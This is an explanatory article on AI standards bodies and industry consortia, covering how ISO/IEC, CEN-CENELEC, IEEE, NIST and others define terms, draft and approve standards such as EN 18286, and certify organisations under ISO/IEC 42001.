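# Standards bodies and industry consortia for AI safety, explainability and fairness

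## What AI standards are and who writes them

AI standards are published documents that set out agreed terms, methods and requirements for building, testing, explaining and managing AI systems. Committees of engineers, lawyers, civil servants and company staff write most of them, under organisations that were setting standards for electrical equipment long before AI. The main international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), first met in April 2018. It had published six documents by December 2020, according to an archived page from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. By July 2026 it had published 44 and had 48 more in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. European and national committees, a US government institute and a number of industry groups also publish their own documents, and these similarly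 named documents serve quite different purposes.

### How a standard differs from a law, a policy or a principle

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for common use. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system did and when, shows how standards differ from principles, laws and company policies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks in its AI Principles for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions. This is a statement of principle, so a company would struggle to prove that it had complied, and others would struggle to prove that it had not. The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, to build in automatic event logs or face fines, but it leaves much of the engineering open. A company's own policy might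 specify which events its engineers log and for how long, but the company can change it at any time. A logging standard gives the company, its customers and an auditor a shared description of what a log should contain. ISO's catalogue listed SC 42's logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft in June 2026. The European committee is drafting another.

Following a standard does not by itself satisfy the law. The British standards body BSI (2023) states in its edition of the AI vocabulary standard that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations. The European standards body ETSI likewise does not guarantee that its AI specification TS 104 224 conforms to any law. But legislators can give a particular standard legal effect, as the EU plans to do under the AI Act. China marks mandatory national standards with the prefix GB and recommended ones with GB/T.

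### Requirements, guidance and reports

Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A requirements standard contains enough "shall" statements for an outsider to check whether an organisation complies. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

International Standards for AI serve different purposes. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) specifies a taxonomy, which is a structured list of the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system.

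A committee publishes a technical specification (TS) when the technology is too immature, or agreement too weak, for a full standard. A TS may contain requirements, as the title of TS 22440-1, a draft on functional safety, indicates. It may also be mainly a guide to methods, like TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which describes approaches to explainability for each stage of a system's life. A technical report (TR) only provides information and cannot contain requirements. Voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US institute NIST, are not part of this system. They recommend a way of working, and readers can adopt whichever parts they choose.

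Certification is an outside body's attestation that someone meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 contains such requirements, so an auditor can certify a company against it. Vocabularies, taxonomies and technical reports don't, so no one can be certified against them. NIST issues no certificates for its framework. ISO doesn't certify anyone itself; separate firms do, and an SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those firms.

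The 44 documents SC 42 has published include technical specifications and technical reports, so far fewer than 44 are sets of checkable rules. Of the five published European documents that Portail Qualité identifies as major, three are technical reports. Letters such as CD, DIS, FDIS or prEN before a document's number mark a draft, which the committee can still change.

### The official bodies

SC 42 (formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is a joint committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and companies take part through them. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating national bodies, up from 31 at the end of 2020, along with 26 observing bodies and more than 800 individual experts. The committee writes documents for use across industries and has joint working groups with specialist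 committees, including those for health informatics and financial services.

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European counterpart, mainly writes standards that support the EU AI Act. It had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 in development. ETSI, which companies and research groups can join directly, concentrates on securing AI systems against attack. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes "Recommendations", many of which deal with AI in communications networks. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a standards arm whose 7000 series covers ethics, transparency and bias.

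National bodies send delegates to the international committees and publish the resulting standards at home. For example, SC 42's version of the AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in July 2022. CEN approved it unchanged on 26 June 2023, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). The national bodies of 34 countries then had until December 2023 to make it a national standard and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. BSI's edition is identical to the original. Outside Europe, adoption is voluntary. India chose to reissue a related report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

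TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the country's security requirements for generative AI services. (ISO's own TC 260 deals with human resource management.) In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors (People's Daily Online, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). That is more than SC 42 has published in total, so the figure must include drafts, standards from other committees, or both.

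Despite its name, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, not a standards body. It has no members or national votes, and it can publish a framework on its own authority. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models and works with their developers. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, holds the United States' seat in ISO and runs SC 42's secretariat.

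### The consortia

A consortium is a group of companies or other organisations that writes shared specifications under its own rules. Because it chooses its members and needs no national ballots, it can move faster than ISO, but its documents have less formal standing.

The Frontier Model Forum brings together developers of the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. MLCommons began with speed benchmarks for machine learning hardware and now also runs AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. The Coalition for Secure AI, which has worked under the open-standards organisation OASIS since 2024, writes security guidance. Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop open-source testing tools with industry.

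Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft started the Partnership on AI in 2016, and universities, media organisations and civil society groups have since joined. Its best-known document, a 2023 framework on synthetic media, recommends that those who build, create or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video disclose that they are AI-generated. Supporters sign up voluntarily, and the framework does not include an audit. The digital rights group Access Now left the partnership in 2020 because it had not seen membership change how the companies behaved. That is one former member's judgement, but without binding requirements the partnership has little evidence to counter it.

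The Coalition for Health AI works only in health care. Its members include hospitals and companies that sell AI to them. It publishes guidance on assessing clinical AI and a template for a "model card", a short standard description of what a tool does and its known limits. In 2025 it issued guidance on responsible AI use with the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals. The guidance is voluntary, but the Joint Commission already inspects hospitals, which could help bring the guidance into practice in a way that most consortium papers can't match.

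Some of these groups have a formal link to the international system. ISO's page for SC 42 lists organisations "in liaison", which can follow and contribute to the committee's work but cannot vote. The list includes MLCommons and Partnership on AI, along with IEEE, ITU, ETSI, the European Commission and Consumers International. It does not include the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Secure AI, the AI Verify Foundation or the Coalition for Health AI.

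### What the words mean, and where the bodies disagree

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which is free to download. It contains definitions, a model of the AI life cycle from inception to retirement, and a list of roles such as AI producer, AI customer and AI subject. It is useful because later documents can borrow its terms, though no one complies with it in any meaningful sense.

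ISO defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. The EU AI Act's definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires the system to be able to infer how to produce its outputs. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. The ISO definition has no such exclusion, so a company can document a product as an AI system under ISO standards even though the product falls outside the Act.

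ISO defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, adopted this wording to keep terms aligned, and noted that an explanation answers "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one. In NIST's framework, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did and what the output means to the user. A bank that tells a rejected applicant which factors counted most has therefore given an explanation in the ISO sense, but a reader of NIST might well call it interpretability. A participant in a workshop of the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, proposed calling a model interpretable if experts can follow its inner workings, and using explainability to mean building a second, simpler algorithm to analyse a model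 that nobody can follow.

Transparency is broader than explainability. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a transparent system as one about which the relevant people can get appropriate information, such as its design goals and assumptions. Good documentation could meet that definition without explaining any single output. IEEE's transparency standard, IEEE 7001, calls for honest information relevant to the causes of an action, in a form its audience can use, which is close to what ISO means by explainability.

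ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Unlike the everyday sense of the word, this definition is neutral. A classifier has to treat some inputs differently or it would give everything the same label. The problem is unwanted bias, which the system's objectives do not require and which can lead to unfair results.

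The report then declines to define fairness, on the grounds that it varies with culture, generation and political opinion. Two of its examples show why the committee distinguished bias from fairness. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can still be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased, but qualified applicants would reasonably call it unfair. A company that follows ISO's terminology exactly must therefore still decide for itself what a fair outcome is, or rely on a law that defines it.

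NIST and the ISO report also classify the sources of bias differently. NIST treats systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society, as separate from statistical and human-cognitive bias. The ISO report puts societal bias under human cognition and has separate headings for data and for engineering decisions.

Safety has the widest range of meanings. ISO and IEC's general guide for safety standards defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so it depends on what society will accept. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), a later specification, defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It also keeps several definitions of some other terms for different fields, because no single definition would suit them all. Among the consortia, the Frontier Model Forum mostly uses "safety" for severe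 risks, such as help with biological weapons, while an AILuminate safety grade describes a chatbot's answers to test prompts. Evidence that a system is safe in one of these senses is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe in the others.

The vocabulary also lags behind the technology. ISO/IEC 22989 came out a few months before ChatGPT, and an amendment on generative AI was still unpublished in June 2026. The catalogue entry for the draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), gives a publication date of 17 March 2027.

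| Body | Type | Members | Main AI document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | International standards committee | National standards bodies: 49 participating, 26 observing (September 2025) | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, AI management systems | Published; open to certification |
| JTC 21 | European standards committee | National standards bodies of CEN and CENELEC countries | EN 18286:2026, quality management for the EU AI Act | Published |
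| ETSI | European standards body | Companies, public agencies, research groups | EN 304 223, baseline security for AI | Published |
| ITU | United Nations agency | Governments, with companies and universities | Recommendation Y.3172, machine learning in networks | Published 2019; voluntary |
| IEEE | Professional association with a standards arm | Individual engineers and companies | IEEE 7000-2021, ethics in system design | Published |
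| BSI | National standards body (UK) | British organisations, through committee ART/1 | British edition of ISO/IEC 22989 | Published; identical to the ISO text |
| TC260 | National standards committee (China) | Chinese agencies, companies and institutes | GB/T 45654-2025, security of generative AI services | Published; recommended |
| NIST | Government institute (US) | None | AI Risk Management Framework | Published 2023; voluntary |
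| Frontier Model Forum | Consortium | Developers of the most capable models | Technical reports on frontier safety frameworks | Published; voluntary |
| MLCommons | Consortium | Companies, universities, non-profits | AILuminate safety benchmark | Released 2024; voluntary |
| Partnership on AI | Consortium | Companies, universities, media, civil society | Synthetic media framework | Published 2023; voluntary |
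| Coalition for Secure AI | Consortium | Technology and security companies | Secure-by-design principles for AI agents | Published 2025; voluntary |
| AI Verify Foundation | Consortium that a government founded | Companies, with Singapore's government | AI Verify testing framework and toolkit | Published; voluntary |
| Coalition for Health AI | Consortium | Hospitals, technology companies, universities | Guidance on responsible AI use, with the Joint Commission | Published 2025; voluntary |

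## How a standard is drafted and approved, and who takes part

National standards bodies decide what ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC publish, but experts from companies, universities, public agencies and campaign groups write the text. A draft passes through fixed stages before publication and can fail at several of them.

### The stages at ISO and IEC

A project starts with a new work item proposal, usually from a national body. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five participating members must also promise to supply experts. A proposal on how organisations should combine human and machine work went to such a vote in early 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

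A working group then writes a working draft and later passes it to the whole committee as a committee draft. The aim at this stage is consensus, which under ISO's definition means that no important interest group maintains its opposition on a substantive issue, even if not everyone agrees.

The Draft International Standard (DIS) then goes to all national members for a twelve-week ballot. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, entered this ballot on 24 November 2025. Each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without a technical reason don't count.

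The quarter rule can be harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 13 against would be nearly a third of the total, so the draft would fail. It would need 30 votes in favour to pass. Support from countries outside the committee makes the quarter rule easier to meet.

If comments lead to technical changes, the committee issues a Final Draft International Standard (FDIS). Countries then have eight weeks to vote yes or no under the same thresholds, and can no longer negotiate the text. A committee can skip this ballot if the DIS passes without needing technical changes.

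### The European route

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and it amended the request in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, divides the work among five working groups. An editor proposes an answer to each comment on a draft, and experts who disagree with the answer can file a "reconsideration request". ETUC reported that the draft on risk management attracted more than 400 of these requests.

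Because these drafts must support a law, the Commission checks them before they go out for public comment. In late 2025 it found so much to improve in the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

The public enquiry follows and normally lasts twelve weeks. Anyone in a CEN-CENELEC country can comment through the national standards body without being a member, and that body then casts a vote. Some national deadlines fall before the European one, so an organisation that hears of a draft late may miss its chance to comment.

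After revising the text, the committee sends it to a Formal Vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's Internal Regulations, a draft passes if at least 55% of the members voting are in favour and those members' countries hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A few populous countries therefore can't pass a draft alone, nor can many small ones if several populous countries oppose it. At ISO, by contrast, Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. Once a European standard passes, even the members that voted against it must publish it unaltered.

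The European and international systems also share texts, so experts don't have to write everything twice. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 covers ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 covers IEC and CENELEC. Under both, the European bodies can vote on a finished international standard, or the two levels can develop one text and vote on it in parallel. JTC 21 has used both methods. It put ISO/IEC 42001 to a European enquiry, aiming to adopt it directly, while the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, went through both systems in parallel, with SC 42 leading the work.

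An international standard adopted in Europe may still be unsuitable for supporting EU law. The European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act use different concepts of risk, and decided that the standard could not be used to meet the Act's quality management duty. JTC 21 therefore had to draft its own text, which became EN 18286.

### IEEE, NIST and the consortia

At IEEE, individuals or organisations vote, not countries. An engineer who is not in a national delegation can therefore vote directly, though usually only after paying for membership or ballot access. IEEE forms a balloting group for each standard, sorts its members by interest, such as producer or user, and checks that no interest dominates. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. If the drafters change the text in response to comments, the group votes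 on it again.

NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework through a request for information and a concept paper in 2021, two public drafts in 2022, and three workshops. More than 240 organisations sent comments, which NIST posted online. NIST staff decided what to change, and the agency published the framework in January 2023. Outsiders had less formal power than national bodies have at ISO, but they could read far more of the discussion.

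Consortia can limit drafting to their members. The Frontier Model Forum develops its technical reports with its member companies, so outsiders may not see a document until it is finished. The Coalition for Secure AI is more open and takes contributions through public online repositories.

### How EN 18286 got through

EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN submitted the draft to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the due date in CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It was the first to reach that stage among the standards the Commission had requested for the AI Act.

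The enquiry closed in January 2026, and the draft failed both conditions. Too few national members voted for it, and their countries held too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, or roughly 23 for each of the draft's approximately 55 pages.

The project editor prepared a response to each comment, and the working group set aside five days in London in early March for the responses that experts still disputed. The German standards body DIN was still inviting comments at that point. It had published its bilingual edition of the draft on 20 February with a comment deadline of 20 April, according to its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A German company that waited for this edition would have missed the European enquiry by four weeks.

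The draft's scope covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, but the later scope in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service.

The Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June, while the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the formal adoption to 12 July. The standard had been published by 24 July, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Publication came six months earlier than the forecast in CEN's catalogue during the enquiry.

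The public cannot easily find out what the opposing countries wanted, because it has no general right to see the comments. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies. Still, the failed enquiry is good evidence that national approval is more than a formality.

### The decision to skip some final votes

Two weeks before that enquiry opened, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the process for late drafts. Their technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result is positive, the draft skips the Formal Vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter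 of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

One objection to the small drafting group is that it moves decisions away from the working groups, where consumer and trade union experts can argue over the wording. An organisation with one part-time expert is less likely to have someone in the small group than a company with several people on the committee.

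Skipping the Formal Vote also makes comments less effective. Normally, a country can support a draft at the enquiry, ask for corrections, and check the corrected text before the Formal Vote. Under the accelerated procedure, the uncorrected text becomes the standard. EN 18286 could not take this route because its enquiry failed, but if enough countries had voted in favour, the procedure would have left its 1,288 comments for a second edition. I think this is the more serious objection, since a first edition can gain legal effect before its known faults are fixed.

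CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and say the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission supported them, and told the committee's November 2025 meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay. A late standard is little use to a company that already has to comply with the law, although this argument for speed became weaker when the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Even the shortened timetable was tight. In February 2026, the working group responsible for bias and datasets was still aiming to send its two drafts to the Commission by 15 June, and the public enquiries could start only after that.

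### Who is in the room

Experts reach JTC 21 mostly through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Who employs the experts is disputed, because the committee's membership list does not include employers.

The committee surveyed its participants in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible people. The European Commission cites the results as showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts, but the survey can't establish this because 49 people didn't respond. If 74 respondents, just over half, belonged to these groups and none of the non-respondents did, the groups' true share would be 38%. The "independents" category is also loose and could include consultants with corporate clients. ETUC, whose representative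 chairs the task group that ran the survey, cautions that the responses may not be representative.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published its own count in January 2025. It found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members, and civil society 9%. Euronews (2025) reported that almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. The two counts were made a few months apart and used different categories, so they may conflict less than they seem to.

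EU law recognises four organisations as representatives of interests that might otherwise be left out: Small Business Standards (SBS), the consumer group ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and the trade union confederation ETUC. They can attend meetings, propose wording, comment on drafts and lead groups. SBS leads the working group that produced EN 18286, ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly follows the work without being closely involved.

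Only national members can vote on the final text, not these organisations. A campaign group that wants to influence a vote has to persuade national bodies or join their delegations, as the non-profit SaferAI has done, and this takes people and money. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, SBS €1.65 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, but these sums cover their standards work in every field, from toys to construction. The Commission accepts that long projects, costs and a lack of specialist skills still hold these organisations back.

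The case for a large industry presence is that companies build the systems, know which tests are feasible, and are the main users of the finished standards. The Commission argues that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and much of the expertise the committee needs. National votes and public enquiries then limit the influence companies gain from their numbers, and the Commission can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

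These checks matter, as the first vote on EN 18286 showed, but they are better at stopping a bad draft than at shaping the text, because most of the wording is settled before the public sees it. National votes are also not fully independent of industry, since a multinational can send staff to the national committees of several countries.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether a process without public minutes or a list of participants allowed for democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, which makes transparency a principle. But when participants use information from outside the official minutes, the same code bars them from revealing who said it, or whom that person works for, without consent.

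In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of one working group and the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked by letter to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025).

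The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and described the Commission's duty to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the drafting process should therefore be open too, with public minutes, a better balance of interests, and participants declaring their affiliations and consultants disclosing their clients.

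The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it does monitor the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. On access, the Commission said that a standard has no legal effect until the EU's Official Journal cites it, so it does not regard drafts as part of EU law. It added that it had to refuse to release drafts and minutes because doing so would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also disclosed that five officials in one unit of its AI Office can log in to the committee's folders, which seems inconsistent with its earlier answer about the minutes.

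Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

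In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, according to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding, so the minutes and the list of affiliations remain closed unless the Commission or CEN-CENELEC chooses to open them.

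### Who can read the finished standards

Standards bodies pay for part of their work by selling documents. DIN lists the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, and a company may need several standards to cover its duties under the AI Act. Experts who contribute text assign the right to exploit it to CEN-CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the finished standards.

The *Public.Resource.Org* case challenged this arrangement. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal materials, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024. The judges reasoned that people must be able to read the rules that EU law applies to them, and that this outweighed the commercial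 interest in keeping the standards behind a paywall. They based their decision on the right of access to documents and did not abolish copyright in standards.

The ruling began to matter for AI in October 2026, when, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Official Journal cited EN 18286. By the Commission's reasoning, the standard is now part of EU law and the Commission must disclose it on request. By the same reasoning, the ruling does not cover drafts, or international standards that the EU has not cited, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

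The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation in the same month. It would create repositories giving people free access to standards developed under EU law, and would strengthen standards bodies' duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also set clearer deadlines and let other organisations contribute to urgent technical work. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

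The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal. Small-business groups welcomed its aims on 3 December, but SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) calls for stronger representation of small companies than the Commission has offered.

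## Management system standards and how certification works

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work, not for how its products perform. The two main ones for AI are ISO/IEC 42001, which any organisation that provides or uses AI can follow, and EN 18286, which supports the EU AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and core wording with ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company that already follows either standard can add AI to its existing audits and reviews. Other companies may first have to set up regular reviews and formal risk management, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group.

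### ISO/IEC 42001 in one company

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells one product, a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for employers. It builds the tool on a language model bought from a larger developer. The company would follow the steps in ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has reissued word for word as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

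The company first defines the scope of its management system. It identifies its own role, who has an interest in the tool, and which of their needs the system will address. Employers want strong shortlists, applicants want fair treatment, and regulators expect the company to obey discrimination law. The company records its decision in a scope statement, which might cover the whole business or, as AIQI Consortium confirms, a single department.

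Top management then writes an AI policy. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving its management system, but the company chooses its own principles. Management also assigns someone to make sure the system conforms to the standard and to report on how well it works. Staff turn the policy into written objectives, measurable where practical, such as answering every applicant's complaint within ten working days.

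Before assessing risks, the company has to set criteria for which ones are acceptable. It might decide that the tool must not shortlist women at a rate more than five percentage points below the rate for men. The company chooses this limit itself because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set one. In the risk assessment, the company then records how each risk could affect the company, individuals and society, how likely it is, and which risks to deal with first. The method has to give comparable results when staff repeat it.

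A separate document, the AI system impact assessment, deals only with consequences for people and society, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The company may intend employers to read every CV, but it can foresee that a busy employer will read only the top twenty and reject everyone else. The company must take the results of the impact assessment into account in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on when to carry out these assessments and how to document them.

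The company next chooses its controls, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) defines as measures that maintain or modify risk. It compares its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. These cover nine areas, including data, suppliers and the system's life cycle. The company can leave controls out and add its own, provided that it justifies its decisions in a statement of applicability. An extract might look like this:

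| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Assessing impact on individuals | Included | The tool affects who gets a job interview |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Included | Past hiring records may reflect discrimination |
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use | Excluded | The company sells the tool but does not use it to hire |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included | Another developer supplies the language model |
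| Quarterly comparison of shortlisting rates by sex and age | Added by the company | The risk assessment calls for it, and Annex A has no such control |

None of the 38 controls mentions a test for bias. One requires the company to define how it will verify and validate the tool and by what criteria. The guidance in Annex B lists fairness among the impacts to consider, but the company chooses the test and the pass mark.

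A risk treatment plan sets out how the company will put its controls into practice. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.

Once the system is running, the company repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change, such as switching to another language model. It also carries out internal audits. The auditors must be impartial, so the engineer who trained the ranking model should not audit the records of that work.

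Suppose the internal audit report shows that engineers retrained the model in June without repeating the impact assessment. The company has to deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar lapses, and check that its correction worked. It keeps a corrective action record as evidence. Top management considers the audit results and monitoring data at its management review, and the review record includes any changes it decides to make.

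### The audit and the certificate

The company could stop here and declare that it follows ISO/IEC 42001. If its customers want outside confirmation, it can pay a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind.

The first audit has two stages. At stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. At stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick one release of the CV tool and ask for its impact assessment, test results and evidence that someone checked the release requirements. They work from samples, so they can miss a problem in a release they didn't pick.

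If the auditors find a major failing, the company must correct it before it can receive a certificate. For a minor failing, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops maintaining the system.

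ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules for certification bodies. It came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so certificates from 2024 predate it. Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), a certification body cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also cannot carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It can teach public courses if it gives only generic information.

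Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year of experience related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. One year is little time to learn how AI systems fail, but the team as a whole must understand the client's kind of AI, including its data quality and bias.

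A lead auditor normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025, three information security audits can count instead. An employer therefore can't assume that the lead auditor for a certificate issued in late 2026 had audited many AI management systems.

ISO/IEC also requires the client to tell the certification body before the audit about any relevant confidential information that it will not show, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

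Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and COFRAC in France, check the certification bodies. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) lists accreditation bodies among the users of ISO/IEC 42006, since they can assess certifiers against it. Accreditation is voluntary for this kind of certificate, so a firm can sell certificates without anyone having checked its competence. A customer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

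The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise product labelling. The company can therefore advertise its management system as certified, but not its CV tool. Certifying the tool would require a product certification scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme can reuse the management system certificate to avoid duplicate checks.

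### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

EN 18286 starts from Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, including CV-screening tools, to have a quality management system. CEN's October 2025 draft shows in detail how a provider could meet this requirement, although JTC 21 revised the text after the failed enquiry vote. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists the same main subjects for the published edition.

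The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a tool that marks down older job applicants would be of poor quality if it broke the law, even if the employer using it was satisfied.

The definition of risk also focuses on the people affected. It combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights. To judge how severe such harm would be, the CV company has to consider how many applicants the tool could affect, whether the company could undo the damage, and whether any of the applicants are under 18.

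The provider first identifies the regulatory requirements that apply to its systems and writes a strategy for complying with them. The strategy has to cover the Act's seven essential requirements for high-risk systems:

- risk management
- data and data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- information for deployers
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

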